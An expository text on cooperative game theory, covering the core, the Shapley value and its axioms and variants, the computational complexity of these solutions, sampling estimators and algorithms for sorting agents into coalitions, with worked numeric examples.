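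When sellers are identical, a tiny change in their number can reverse the outcome. If 1,000 identical buyers face 1,001 sellers and each trades at most one item, the buyers get all the gains from trade. If two sellers leave, the remaining sellers get all the gains instead.

The sellers could also protect themselves by agreeing to sell only as a pair and share the proceeds. One buyer would then face one seller, and the core would allow any price from zero to $100. The original core doesn't reflect this possibility because it depends only on what the sellers can earn without a buyer, which is nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets, which a later section discusses, allow for such a pact.

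## What does the Shapley value reward?

The Shapley value rewards each agent for what it adds, whereas the core depends on whether any group of agents could do better by leaving. If agents join a coalition one at a time, each agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which it changes the value of the group already there. An agent's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over every possible joining order.

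A, B and C can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

Every row adds up to 120, so the averages do too. For n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

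where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the probability that i enters when the other members of S are in the room and nobody else is. A has a 1/3 chance of arriving first, a 1/6 chance of finding only B, a 1/6 chance of finding only C, and a 1/3 chance of finding both. Its value is therefore 0 + 90/6 + 80/6 + 50/3 = 45. The formula needs the value of every coalition, so for large groups people usually estimate the shares from a sample of orders, which the next section covers.

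### Why A and B would still leave

Under this division A and B receive 85 together, but they could earn 90 without C, so the division is outside the core, which contains only (50, 40, 30). C gets 5 more than the core allows because in two of the six orders it arrives second and collects 70 or 80.

So a division can meet all of Shapley's conditions for a fair rule and still give two agents a reason to leave. This conflict never arises in convex games, where the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners, and it often doesn't arise in other games either. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, give an exact test for superadditive games with three agents. If no agent earns anything alone, the Shapley value is in the core exactly when v(N) is at least what the best pair earns plus a quarter of the other two pairs' combined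 earnings. In the running example, v(ABC) would have to be at least 90 + 150/4 = 127.5. The game has a core if v(ABC) is at least 120, but is convex only if it is at least 170. If all combinations of pair values are equally likely, 64% of the three-agent superadditive games that have a core pass the test, while only 30% are convex.

The two rules differ more sharply in the market with one buyer and two sellers, where the core gives the buyer the full $100. A seller adds $100 only if it arrives after the buyer and before the other seller, which happens in one order out of six. The Shapley value therefore gives each seller about $16.67 and the buyer about $66.67. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) analyzes larger markets where traders own single gloves and a matching pair sells for $1. With seven left gloves and eight right gloves, each left-glove owner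 gets about 61 cents and each right-glove owner about 34 cents. In the core, each left-glove owner would get $1 and the right-glove owners nothing. Shapley thought the value gave the larger side some credit for being able to make itself the scarce side by withdrawing traders. As the market grows, that credit shrinks and the value approaches the competitive outcome.

Moretti and Patrone (2008), in *Transversality of the Shapley value*, don't think the conflict with the core is a serious drawback if the value describes what an agent can expect before the game starts, rather than a payment to be made afterwards. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure, published by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 1996, that supports this reading. In its simplest version, one agent, chosen at random, proposes a division for everyone. If any agent refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the others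 start again without it.

Suppose the draw picks A. If B or C refuses, those two bargain over 70 and can expect 35 each, so A offers them 35 each and keeps 50. By the same reasoning, B would offer A and C 40 each and keep 40, and C would offer A and B 45 each and keep 30. On average A gets (50 + 40 + 45)/3 = 45, B gets 40 and C gets 35, which are their Shapley values. The procedure avoids the trouble with A and B only because its rules do not let a pair propose a deal of its own. The random-proposer game discussed earlier allowed such deals, and A preferred one.

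### Four axioms and one rule

Shapley started not from the story of the room but from a list of axioms that only one rule satisfies. In the form that most textbooks now use, there are four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** two agents who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null player:** an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
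- **Additivity:** if the agents play two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

To see how the axioms determine the answer, suppose A, B and C have a second project, which earns 120 if all three take part and nothing otherwise. When this project is added to the original game, the pairs still earn 90, 80 and 70, and the three together earn 240.

Three separate projects would together produce the same numbers: one worth 90 that needs only A and B, one worth 80 that needs A and C, and one worth 70 that needs B and C. C is a null player in the first and gets nothing, while A and B are symmetric and get 45 each. Likewise, A and C get 40 each from the second, and B and C get 35 each from the third. By additivity, A gets 85, B gets 80 and C gets 75 in the combined game. By symmetry, each player gets 40 from the project that needed all three. Subtracting that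 leaves 45 for A, 40 for B and 35 for C in the original game.

The same argument works for any number of agents, because any game can be written as a sum of projects that each need every member of one group, if projects can have negative values. The axioms divide each project's value equally among the agents it needs. Theorists call each agent's share a Harsanyi dividend, and an agent's Shapley value is the sum of its dividends.

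### Paying only for marginal contributions

Serrano finds it surprising that this proof yields marginal contributions, since only the null player axiom hints at them. He also thinks additivity has the least moral content of the four axioms and serves mainly to simplify the calculation. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that additivity is unnecessary. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the null player and additivity axioms with strong monotonicity: if a game changes so that an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the agent's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms.

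An agent's Shapley value therefore depends only on its own marginal contributions. Suppose B and C find a better way of working, which raises their joint earnings from 70 to 100 and the total for all three agents from 120 to 150. A still adds 90 to B, 80 to C and 50 to the pair, so its Shapley value stays at 45, and B and C each gain 15. Under the nucleolus, A's share would fall from 50 to 40. An agent's share under the nucleolus can even fall when only the grand coalition's earnings rise, as Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974.

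Young starts his proof from games in which all agents are interchangeable, where efficiency and symmetry require an equal split. He reaches every other game by subtracting projects of the kind described above. If one of the projects does not need an agent, removing that project leaves the agent's marginal contributions unchanged, so its share must be the same as in the simpler game. The agents that every project needs are interchangeable and split what remains equally. The published version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), recommends the value for dividing costs when the underlying game keeps changing, because participants in a shared project then know that becoming more useful will never leave them worse off.

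### Do the axioms make it fair?

Whether the Shapley value is fair matters to people who want to use it to divide money, including money that humans and AI systems earn together, so its axioms are worth examining. Engineers can use it to credit learning agents for a team's reward without caring whether it is fair.

Efficiency is hard to object to in a superadditive game, where it only rules out leaving value undistributed. In other games it can be unreasonable. Moretti and Patrone give the example of two agents who earn 1 each alone and 0 together. Efficiency requires their payoffs to sum to 0, although they could earn a total of 2 by working separately.

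Symmetry means that equally useful agents receive the same value, whatever else distinguishes them. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5 and three have 1 each. Any two of the three largest parties can form a majority, and the smallest three never make a difference. The Shapley value therefore gives the party with 5 seats a third of the power, as much as each party with 46. This may describe its influence well, but few voters would consider it fair representation.

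The Shapley value does not reward effort either. In another of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a field but does no work, and landless peasants grow the crop. Suppose two peasants can each grow 10 units on the field. The landlord adds 0, 10 or 20 units, depending on whether he joins first, second or third, so he gets the average, 10, and each peasant gets 5. Shapley put "fair division" in quotation marks when he described this solution. He also considered small farmers who own different amounts of land and labour. In that case, the value is a compromise between paying people for their land and paying them for their work, with weights that depend on how output responds to labour.

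A defender can reply that the characteristic function should subtract effort. If each peasant's effort is valued at 2, the two peasants and the landlord together produce a net value of 16. The landlord still gets half of that, 8, for owning the field, and each peasant gets 6 from the crop, of which 2 covers the effort. This compensates the peasants for working but doesn't reward them for it.

Responsibility for harm creates a similar problem. In the reverse of the earlier example, B and C would have earned 100 together and all three 150, but A sabotaged B and C's equipment and cut these figures to 70 and 120. The sabotage does not change A's marginal contributions, so A still receives 45, and B and C bear the whole loss. An arbitrator could fine A separately or calculate the shares from what the coalitions would have earned without the sabotage, but the axioms do not require either.

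Under the null player axiom, an agent who cannot contribute gets nothing, however badly off it is. An equal split satisfies the Shapley value's other three axioms, so only this one rules it out. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) place the Shapley value in a large family of rules that also includes equal division and the solidarity value, and they distinguish these rules partly by how each treats special players such as the null player. Someone who thinks every member of a group is entitled to a minimum will reject the axiom, and no theorem about the Shapley value can then persuade them.

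Additivity prevents an arbitrator from considering the agents' dealings as a whole, so if B did badly in one project, the arbitrator cannot compensate B in the next. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa questioned the axiom in 1957. Moretti and Patrone note that this criticism concerns the value as a method of arbitration, which is not how Shapley first presented it. Moretti and Patrone also find additivity natural for sharing costs. If towns share the costs of building and running a plant, additivity makes each town's total bill the same whether they divide the two costs separately or together, so no town gains by arguing over which way to do it.

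The value can be defended without comparing unrelated games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the shares even if they apply only to games built from the one in question and its subgames. Hart and Mas-Colell assign each group a number, its potential, and pay each agent the amount by which the potential would fall if that agent left. The payments must add up to what the group earns. In the running example, each pair's potential is therefore half its earnings, or 45, 40 and 35 for the three pairs. The potential of all three agents together must be 80, because (80 − 35) + (80 − 40) + (80 − 45) = 120. The three terms are the Shapley values of A, B and C.

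Roger Myerson's 1980 condition of balanced contributions has a more obvious moral appeal. For any two agents, each one's departure must change the other's share by the same amount. If B left, A and C would split 80 equally and A would lose 5, which is also what B would lose if A left. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies both this condition and efficiency. The condition ignores effort and need, but under it no agent can fairly complain that another gains more from their cooperation.

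All these arguments take the characteristic function as given, but a dispute about fairness may be a dispute about its values. Suppose the two peasants could also farm common land and grow 6 each there. The landlord would then add only 4 for each peasant who joined before him, so his share would drop from 10 to 4, and each peasant would get 8. Whether the peasants may use the commons depends on law and history and can't be settled by the axioms.

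### Three variants

Each rule below still uses marginal contributions but changes which coalitions an agent can expect to join. The table shows the results for the running example.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 45 | 40 | 35 | 120 |
| Banzhaf index | 55 | 50 | 45 | 150 |
| Owen value, with A and B in a union | 55 | 50 | 15 | 120 |
| Myerson value, with no link between A and C | 31.7 | 66.7 | 21.7 | 120 |

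The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed for voting in the 1960s, gives every coalition of the other agents the same probability, as if each of them tossed a coin to decide whether to join. A is then equally likely to join nobody, B, C or both, and its average contribution is (0 + 90 + 80 + 50)/4 = 55. The three agents' shares add up to 150, but they have only 120 to divide. Scaling the shares down to that total gives A 44, B 40 and C 36.

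Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, argues that this scaling hides an inconsistency. He imagines agents joining at random times between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf index corresponds to each agent assuming it will join at exactly ½ while everyone else joins at random, so the agents' assumptions contradict one another. Under the Shapley value, each agent assumes its own time is as random as the others'. Among the rules of this type for voting games, only the Shapley value always produces shares that add up to 1.

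Because of this inconsistency, a small shift in votes can change the rescaled Banzhaf index sharply. In an example from Weber, a motion needs 55% of the votes. Three parties hold 40%, 30% and 20%, and a huge number of tiny voters share the rest. The index gives the three parties almost no power. But if the largest party gives a very small part of its votes to the tiny voters, each of the three parties ends up with about a third of the power. This is a good reason for an assembly that uses the index to set voting weights to prefer the Shapley value.

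Guillermo Owen's 1977 value is for agents who have already formed unions. *The shapley value* (Winter, 2002) surveys this and other ways of adapting the rule to groups that exist before the game begins. Under Owen's value, the members of a union must arrive with no outsider between them. If A and B form a union, C can only arrive first, when it adds nothing, or last, when it adds 30. Its share falls from 35 to 15, the same amount it would get by splitting the gains equally with a single firm that owned both A and B. A and B each get 10 more. The union isn't necessarily stable, though, because A and C now receive 70 together and could earn 80 as a pair.

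The Myerson value, also from 1977, applies to agents that can cooperate only along the links of a network. Suppose A can communicate with B, and B with C, but A and C have no direct link. A and C then earn nothing as a pair, while the other coalitions earn what they did before. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this changed game. It raises B's share from 40 to about 66.7, because A and C now need B to reach each other. A and C would each gain about 13.3 by adding a direct link. Myerson proved that his rule is the only one that gives each connected group exactly what it earns and makes every link worth the same to the two agents it joins.

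## Can the shares be computed when there are many agents?

Seven numbers, one for each coalition, describe the game of A, B and C, but thirty agents can form 1,073,741,823 coalitions. The formula for the Shapley value and the test for the core both use the value of every coalition. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) treat difficulty of computation as a flaw in a solution, because a rule of fairness that takes a supercomputer to apply seems unfair for that reason alone.

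Even writing the game down is a problem, because an algorithm that has to read a billion values cannot be quick. Computer scientists therefore look for compact representations, which are short descriptions that can be used to calculate what any coalition earns. No scheme can shorten every game, because a game might consist of a billion unrelated numbers. But agents usually affect one another in a limited number of ways, and a compact representation can list those instead.

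### Networks of pairs

In a graph game, each pair of agents has a link with a weight, and a coalition earns the total weight of the links between its members. Deng and Papadimitriou suggest thinking of cities that share the income from the highways between them. A game with thirty agents can be described with at most 435 weights.

In a graph game, a link's weight counts toward a coalition's value only when both of the agents it connects are members, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the weight. This division is also the nucleolus.

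A coalition that leaves keeps its internal links and loses its links to everyone else. Under the Shapley value it received half the total weight of those lost links, so it gains by leaving only if that total is negative. A link has negative weight when its two agents get in each other's way. For example, if the link between agents 1 and 2 is worth 4, the link between 1 and 3 is worth 3, and the link between 2 and 3 is worth −5, all three earn 2 together, but 1 and 2 earn 4 without agent 3, so the core is empty. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that the core of a graph game is empty exactly when the agents can be split into two groups whose connecting links have a negative total weight.

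Thirty agents can split into two groups in more than 500 million ways. Deciding whether any of these splits has a negative total is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking a particular split is easy because it only requires adding up some weights. An agent that has found a group that should leave can therefore prove it quickly, but an arbitrator may have no short proof that no such group exists.

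The difficulty disappears if no weight is negative. A division is then in the core exactly when the income from each link can be split between its two agents so that each agent's total equals their share in the division. A standard network flow algorithm can test this quickly.

The bargaining set is harder to check than the core, because each possible objection requires a new search for an answer to it. Deng and Papadimitriou could not say whether any algorithm, however slow, can always determine if a game has a von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set.

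### Weights and a target

Suppose a job needs 6 units of computing power, and five agents have 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 units. Any coalition with at least 6 units earns 1, and any other coalition earns nothing. This is a weighted voting game, and it takes only six numbers to describe. Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues use this example in *On the Computational Complexity of Weighted Voting Games* to show which questions are easy.

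The core is easy to compute. It is non-empty only if there is a veto player, an agent without whom no coalition has any value. Veto players can be found by removing each agent in turn and checking whether the rest still reach the target. If there are veto players, the nucleolus divides everything equally among them.

No agent in the example has a veto, because the three smaller agents can do the job without the two larger ones, and vice versa. The two groups share a total of 1, so at least one of them must receive ½ or less, even though it could earn 1 on its own. The nucleolus gives each smaller agent 1/6 and each larger one 1/4. In larger games without a veto player, computing the least core is NP-hard. Determining whether the nucleolus gives a particular agent anything is also hard.

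Elkind and colleagues prove this hardness by starting from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. That problem is hard only when the numbers are large. If the weights are small whole numbers, their algorithm finds the least core in reasonable time.

The Shapley value behaves similarly. An agent's share is the probability that it brings the total up to the target when agents join in random order, so computing it means counting the coalitions that reach the target only if that agent joins. This is #P-hard in general, and #P-hard problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. When the weights are small whole numbers, the share can be computed from a table of how many coalitions have each size and total weight. An agent with 3 units completes the job if the agents before it have 3, 4 or 5 units. One of the four other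 agents has that much alone, and so does every pair of them. The agent is equally likely to join in any of the five positions, so its share is 1/5 × 1/4 + 1/5 = 1/4, which here equals its share under the nucleolus. For thirty agents with 500 units between them, filling in the table takes under half a million additions per agent, while the direct method checks over 500 million coalitions.

### Rules with exceptions

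Links between pairs cannot describe the original game of A, B and C, because links worth 90, 80 and 70 would add up to 240, but the three agents earn only 120 together. The description needs one more rule, which subtracts 120 when all three are present. In *Marginal Contribution Nets*, Ieong and Shoham describe a game as a list of such rules. Each rule gives an amount and names the agents who must be present, and sometimes agents who must be absent, for the rule to apply. A coalition's value is the sum of the amounts from the rules that apply to it.

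Take three new agents, a, b and c, with these rules:

- a and b: 6
- b: 2
- a and not c: 3

Together a and b earn 11, because all three rules apply. When c joins, the last rule stops applying and the total falls to 8. By additivity, the Shapley value can treat each rule as a separate game:

| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b: 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b: 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a and not c: 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
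| Total | 4.5 | 5 | −1.5 |

Under the last rule, a adds 3 if it joins before c, which happens in half of all orders, and c removes that 3 when it joins. If c joins first, the rule never applies. On average, a gains 1.5 and c loses 1.5. The three shares add up to 8, as they should.

More generally, suppose a rule worth w needs p agents present and q agents absent. If q is at least 1, each of the p agents gets w(p − 1)!q!/(p + q)! and each of the q agents loses wp!(q − 1)!/(p + q)!. If q is zero, the p agents split w equally. The time to compute all the shares grows in proportion to the length of the list.

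Rules can describe any game, but some games need exponentially many. Allowing exceptions can greatly shorten the list. For example, if every coalition with at least one agent earns 1, a list without exceptions needs a rule for every coalition. With exceptions, one rule per agent is enough: the first agent earns 1, the second earns 1 if the first is absent, the third earns 1 if the first two are absent, and so on.

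A short description of a game doesn't always make it easy to work with. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed listing only the coalitions that earn more than they could by splitting into smaller groups. Ieong and Shoham point out that finding any other coalition's value is then NP-complete, because it requires finding the best way to split that coalition. Airiau notes that determining whether a core exists is also NP-hard for superadditive games.

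Checking whether a division is in the core is also hard in general for games described by rules. Looking for two groups that would do better apart is no longer enough. In one of Ieong and Shoham's examples, four agents earn 1 together. Agent 1 earns 3/4 with any one of the others, and those three also earn 3/4 as a trio. The agents can't earn more than 1 by splitting into separate groups, but the core is empty because they would earn 1.25 under Grabisch's four-agent timetable, which combines these pairs with the trio.

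Their algorithm is fast when the network of interactions resembles a tree. It arranges the agents in small overlapping clusters and works inwards from the outermost ones. For each combination of agents in a cluster, it records the smallest amount by which their shares exceed what they could earn by leaving, counting any allies further out who might leave with them. It can then ignore those outer agents, because they affect the rest only through the cluster. The computing time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, but not with the number of agents. In a supply chain where each firm deals only with its neighbours, two firms per cluster are enough.

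### Sampling the joining orders

When a game has no convenient structure, the usual method is to estimate the Shapley value. The computer draws a random joining order, records what each agent adds on arrival, repeats this many times and averages the results. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, calculated how many orders are enough. To estimate an agent's share within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

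m ≥ ln(2/δ) r² / (2ε²)

orders, where r is the difference between the largest and smallest contributions the agent can make. An earlier bound, by Castro and colleagues, relied on the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. This one holds for any number.

If contributions lie between 0 and 1, sampling about 18,400 orders gives an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. The required number of orders does not depend on the number of agents.

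The total computation does grow with the number of agents, though, because each order requires about n evaluations of v, or about 553,000 in all for thirty agents. The 95% confidence level also applies to each agent's estimate separately. Being 95% confident that all thirty estimates are within 0.01 requires a δ thirty times smaller, which raises the number of orders to about 35,500.

A more serious limitation is that 0.01 is an absolute error. If thirty agents divide a total of 1, the average share is 0.033, so an error of 0.01 is 30% of it. For a percentage error, *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) replaces ε with ε times the agent's share. Estimating an average share to within 1% of itself would then take about 16.6 million orders. A second bound from Maleki and colleagues uses the variance of an agent's contributions and can require fewer orders. If the agent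 adds 1 in one order out of thirty and nothing in the rest, this bound gives 5.8 million. They also suggest sampling separately for each position in the order, which helps when an agent's contribution depends mostly on how many others are already there.

Sampling makes no sense for small games. The running example has only six orders, but by the first formula, estimating A's share to within a dollar would take about 15,000 samples.

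### Getting more out of each evaluation

An agent's Shapley value is also the weighted average value of coalitions that include it minus the weighted average value of coalitions that don't. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) estimates the two averages separately, so one evaluation of v(S) can improve the estimate for every agent, whether or not it is in S. The drawback is noise, because the method may have to find a small difference between two large averages, as when every coalition earns about 1,000 and each agent adds about 1.

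In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) reduce the noise by first fitting a simple model to the sampled coalition values. The model can be linear or made of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Shapley values are additive, so the Shapley value of the real game is the model's Shapley value plus that of the model's errors. Only the errors need sampling, and they are small if the model fits well.

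The tests used eight datasets in which the "agents" were the inputs to a prediction model and the value was the model's prediction. Each method could evaluate 40 coalitions per agent. The error below is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true shares, divided by the sum of the squared true shares. The last column gives its square root, which is easier to interpret.

| Method | Mean squared error | Square root |
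|---|---|---|
| Sampling joining orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Linear regression (Kernel SHAP) | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Linear regression with better sampling (Leverage SHAP) | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Decision trees with correction (Tree MSR) | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

With very few evaluations, the trees have too little data to learn from and do worse than Kernel SHAP. On the larger datasets, the prediction model was a forest of decision trees, which probably favours a method that fits trees. Simple sampling was already accurate enough for many purposes at this budget.

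*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reduces the number of evaluations needed to guarantee accurate estimates. An algorithm from 2024 needed a number proportional to (n/ε²) log(n/δ) to keep the distance between the whole list of estimates and the true list below ε. The n inside the logarithm came from bounding each agent's error separately, as in the calculation for thirty agents above. Li and colleagues remove it by bounding the error of the whole list at once, and their method uses memory proportional to n. They also explain that evaluating each sampled coalition together with the coalition of all the other agents always helps if the product of the two values is positive on average, as it is in most games where no coalition has a negative value.

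### Estimating the core

Sampling works well for the Shapley value because the value is an average. The core is harder to estimate because a division is ruled out if even one coalition would gain by leaving. Suppose someone tests a division on 3,000 coalitions drawn at random from thirty agents and finds none that would gain. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of all coalitions would gain, but that could still be a million coalitions. They might also be the ones most likely to form. Pairs can form more easily than groups of fifteen, for example, but only 435 of the billion possible coalitions are pairs, so the sample would almost certainly include none of them.

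Sampling coalitions can produce a division as well as test one. Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia showed in 2021 that a linear program restricted to sampled coalitions finds a division that satisfies the least-core condition for most coalitions. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Another approach is to start with a few coalitions, compute a division that satisfies them, look for a coalition that would still leave, add it to the list and repeat. This gives an exact answer if the search is exact, and Ieong and Shoham's algorithm can do that search for tree-like networks.

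Neural networks can estimate the shares without running the optimisation for each new game. In 2022 Daphne Cornelisse and colleagues trained networks on solved games to estimate Shapley values and least-core divisions for new ones, including games with more agents than those in training. A trained network is fast, but its answers come with no guarantee, so a group that cares about stability still has to check whether any coalition would gain by leaving.

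### When nobody knows v

The hardness results concern worst cases. No algorithm is likely to be fast on every network or every set of weights, but many practical games have small weights, few negative links or a tree-like structure, which can make them easier to solve. A group of ten agents has only 1,023 coalitions, and a laptop can compute any of the main solutions for it almost instantly.

Often the larger difficulty is that nobody has measured the 1,023 coalition values. Witter and colleagues point out that evaluating v can mean running a model again or even retraining it. For a team of AI agents, it can mean giving the same task to a different combination of agents and measuring how well they do. Suppose each attempt costs a dollar and the value of a team is its success rate. If a team succeeds about half the time, it takes about 100 attempts to estimate its success rate to within 10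 percentage points. At 100 attempts per coalition, measuring every coalition of ten agents would cost about $102,000.

The Shapley value needs far fewer attempts, because luck averages out across joining orders and one attempt per sampled coalition is enough. A contribution measured this way can range from −1 to 1, so r is 2. Maleki and colleagues' formula then gives 738 orders as enough to estimate each agent's share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, which would cost about $7,400.

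Luck is a bigger problem for the core and the nucleolus. Both depend on the most dissatisfied coalitions, and when the values are noisy, a coalition may appear dissatisfied only because its attempts went unusually well. Small errors can also change the answer completely. In the game of A, B and C, underestimating the grand coalition's earnings by $1 would make the core appear empty, but would change each agent's Shapley value by only 33 cents.

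## How should agents be sorted into teams?

Most of the solutions so far divide the earnings of a grand coalition that everyone has already joined. In a game that is not superadditive, the agents may earn more in separate teams, so someone first has to work out which teams to form. Computer scientists call this problem coalition structure generation. Given v, the task is to find the partition of the agents whose coalitions have the greatest total value.

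The model suits the kind of coalition that Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues (2015) describe. Such a coalition forms for a purpose, dissolves when it no longer serves it, and coordinates its own members but not outsiders. If the agents share the same goals, finding the best partition is enough. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings point out in *Computational Coalition Formation* that selfish agents must also agree on how to share the gains.

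We can count the possible partitions by adding agents one at a time. If the existing agents have formed k coalitions, a new agent can join any of them or stay alone, so each old partition leads to k + 1 new ones. The five partitions of three agents become 15 when a fourth arrives. Ten agents have 115,975 partitions, and twenty have about 5 × 10¹³.

### Finding the best partition

Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 earn 30, 40, 25 and 45 alone. The second column of the table gives what larger groups earn as a single team. Agents 1 and 2 hinder each other, earning a total of 50 as a pair but 70 apart. Agents 3 and 4 earn 80 as a pair, which is 10 more than they earn apart.

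| Agents | As one team | Best way of splitting up | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 1, 3 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 1, 4 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 2, 3 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| 2, 4 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| 3, 4 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 140 | 150 | 150 |

Dynamic programming fills in the last two columns from the top down. For each group, it tries every way of cutting the group in two and adds the best totals already computed for the two parts. Agents 2, 3 and 4, for example, earn 115 as a team, but agent 2 earns 40 alone and the other two can earn 80, so the three can earn 120 by splitting up. For all four agents, the best cut separates agent 1 from the rest and gives 30 + 120 = 150. Tracing the cuts back gives the optimum, in which agents 1 and 2 work alone and agents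 3 and 4 work together.

This takes 25 cuts, which is more work than checking all 15 partitions. With eight or more agents, the method takes less work than checking every partition. With twenty, it needs about 1.7 billion cuts, while there are roughly 30,000 times as many partitions.

Many of these cuts are redundant. The algorithm can reach the optimum above by cutting off agent 1 first, by cutting off agent 2 first, or by separating the two pairs and then splitting agents 1 and 2. Here it could skip every cut of a three-agent group and still find the optimum. *An improved dynamic programming algorithm for coalition structure generation* (Rahwan and Jennings, 2008) leaves out redundant cuts systematically. With 25 agents, the improved version performs 38.7% of the original operations, and it needs between a third and two thirds of the memory.

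Dynamic programming gives no answer until it has finished. Sandholm and colleagues developed an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer whenever it is stopped and improves that answer if given more time. It starts with the grand coalition and every way of splitting it in two. With four agents, that makes eight partitions. The best of them earns 145, with either agent 1 or agent 3 alone and the other three as a team.

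The search misses the optimum, but it guarantees at least 1/n of the optimal value for n agents if no coalition has a negative value. Every coalition appears in one of the partitions it checks, so the best total it finds is at least the value of the best single coalition. The optimal partition contains at most n coalitions, none worth more than that one. No algorithm can give any guarantee after checking fewer partitions, because a coalition missing from them could be worth any amount.

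A guarantee of 1/n is weak. For twenty agents, the search has to check 524,288 partitions to guarantee 5% of the optimum. Checking one more partition, in which every agent works alone, doubles the guarantee to 10%. The result is often much better than the guarantee, as in the example, where 145 is 97% of the optimum.

If some values are negative, Sandholm and colleagues propose raising every coalition's value by the same amount, but this favours partitions with many coalitions. If 20 were added to every value in the example, four separate agents would total 220 and the true optimum only 210. Raising each coalition's value by a fixed amount per member avoids this, because every partition then gains the same total.

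### Ruling out partitions by team size

*An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) presents a different algorithm, which groups the partitions by the sizes of their coalitions. Four agents can form one team of four, a team of three and a single, two pairs, a pair and two singles, or four singles. The algorithm first reads through the coalition values and records the highest for each size. During this pass, it can also add each coalition's value to that of the remaining agents, so it already finds the 145.

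The four singles together earn 140, so only the pattern of a pair and two singles remains to be searched. No pair earns more than 80 and no single agent more than 45, so a partition with this pattern can earn at most 80 + 45 + 45 = 170. Because that is above 145, the algorithm has to search further. If no pair earned more than 50, the limit would be 140 and the algorithm could skip all six partitions at once. It can also abandon a partition halfway. For example, agents 1 and 2 earn 50 as a pair, so adding two singles at 45 each would bring the total to at most 140.

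With 25 agents, the algorithm found partitions worth more than 90% of the optimum in 10% of the time it needed to find the optimum. How much it can skip depends on the coalition values, whereas dynamic programming does the same amount of work for any values. Researchers have therefore combined the two. One early hybrid ran dynamic programming up to a chosen coalition size and then switched, but the best size at which to switch depended on the values. ODP-IP runs both methods in parallel and stops when either finishes. *ODSS* (Changder, Aknine and colleagues, 2020) describes another hybrid of the two.

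These algorithms always find the optimum if they run to the end, but even ODP-IP handles only 30 to 40 agents, according to *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025). Memory is part of the reason, since 40 agents can form more than a trillion coalitions.

Larger groups need heuristics, which look for a good partition without proving that it is the best. One simple method starts with each agent alone and repeatedly merges the two coalitions that gain most from merging. In the example, it merges agents 3 and 4 and then stops, having reached the optimal partition. Because it never splits a coalition, it cannot undo a bad early merge.

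A search that can split coalitions can still get stuck at a partition that is not the best. Suppose it starts from the grand coalition and moves only to partitions that earn more. If it first separates agent 3 from the rest, it reaches a partition that earns 145, and no single split or merger improves on that. Simulated annealing escapes such partitions by sometimes accepting a worse one, which it does less often as the search continues.

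SALDAE, an algorithm from Taguelmimt and colleagues, instead keeps a list of promising partitions and always continues from the most valuable one. It can therefore return to the partition in which agent 1 works alone and reach a value of 150 with one more split. When it finds a new best partition, it also checks the partitions on a path between the old best and the new one. It runs several searches in parallel and keeps them from examining the same partitions.

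The researchers compared SALDAE with two earlier heuristics on randomly generated games with 4 to 20 agents, few enough to compute the optimum. With values drawn from an exponential distribution, SALDAE found the optimum in 91% of runs, compared with 7% and 5% for the other two. With another distribution, the three were nearly tied. SALDAE can handle thousands of agents, but nobody knows the optimum for games of that size, so the researchers could only measure how much each heuristic improved on every agent working alone. With that many agents, a program also has to calculate each coalition's value as needed, for instance from a compact representation.

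### Letting agents choose

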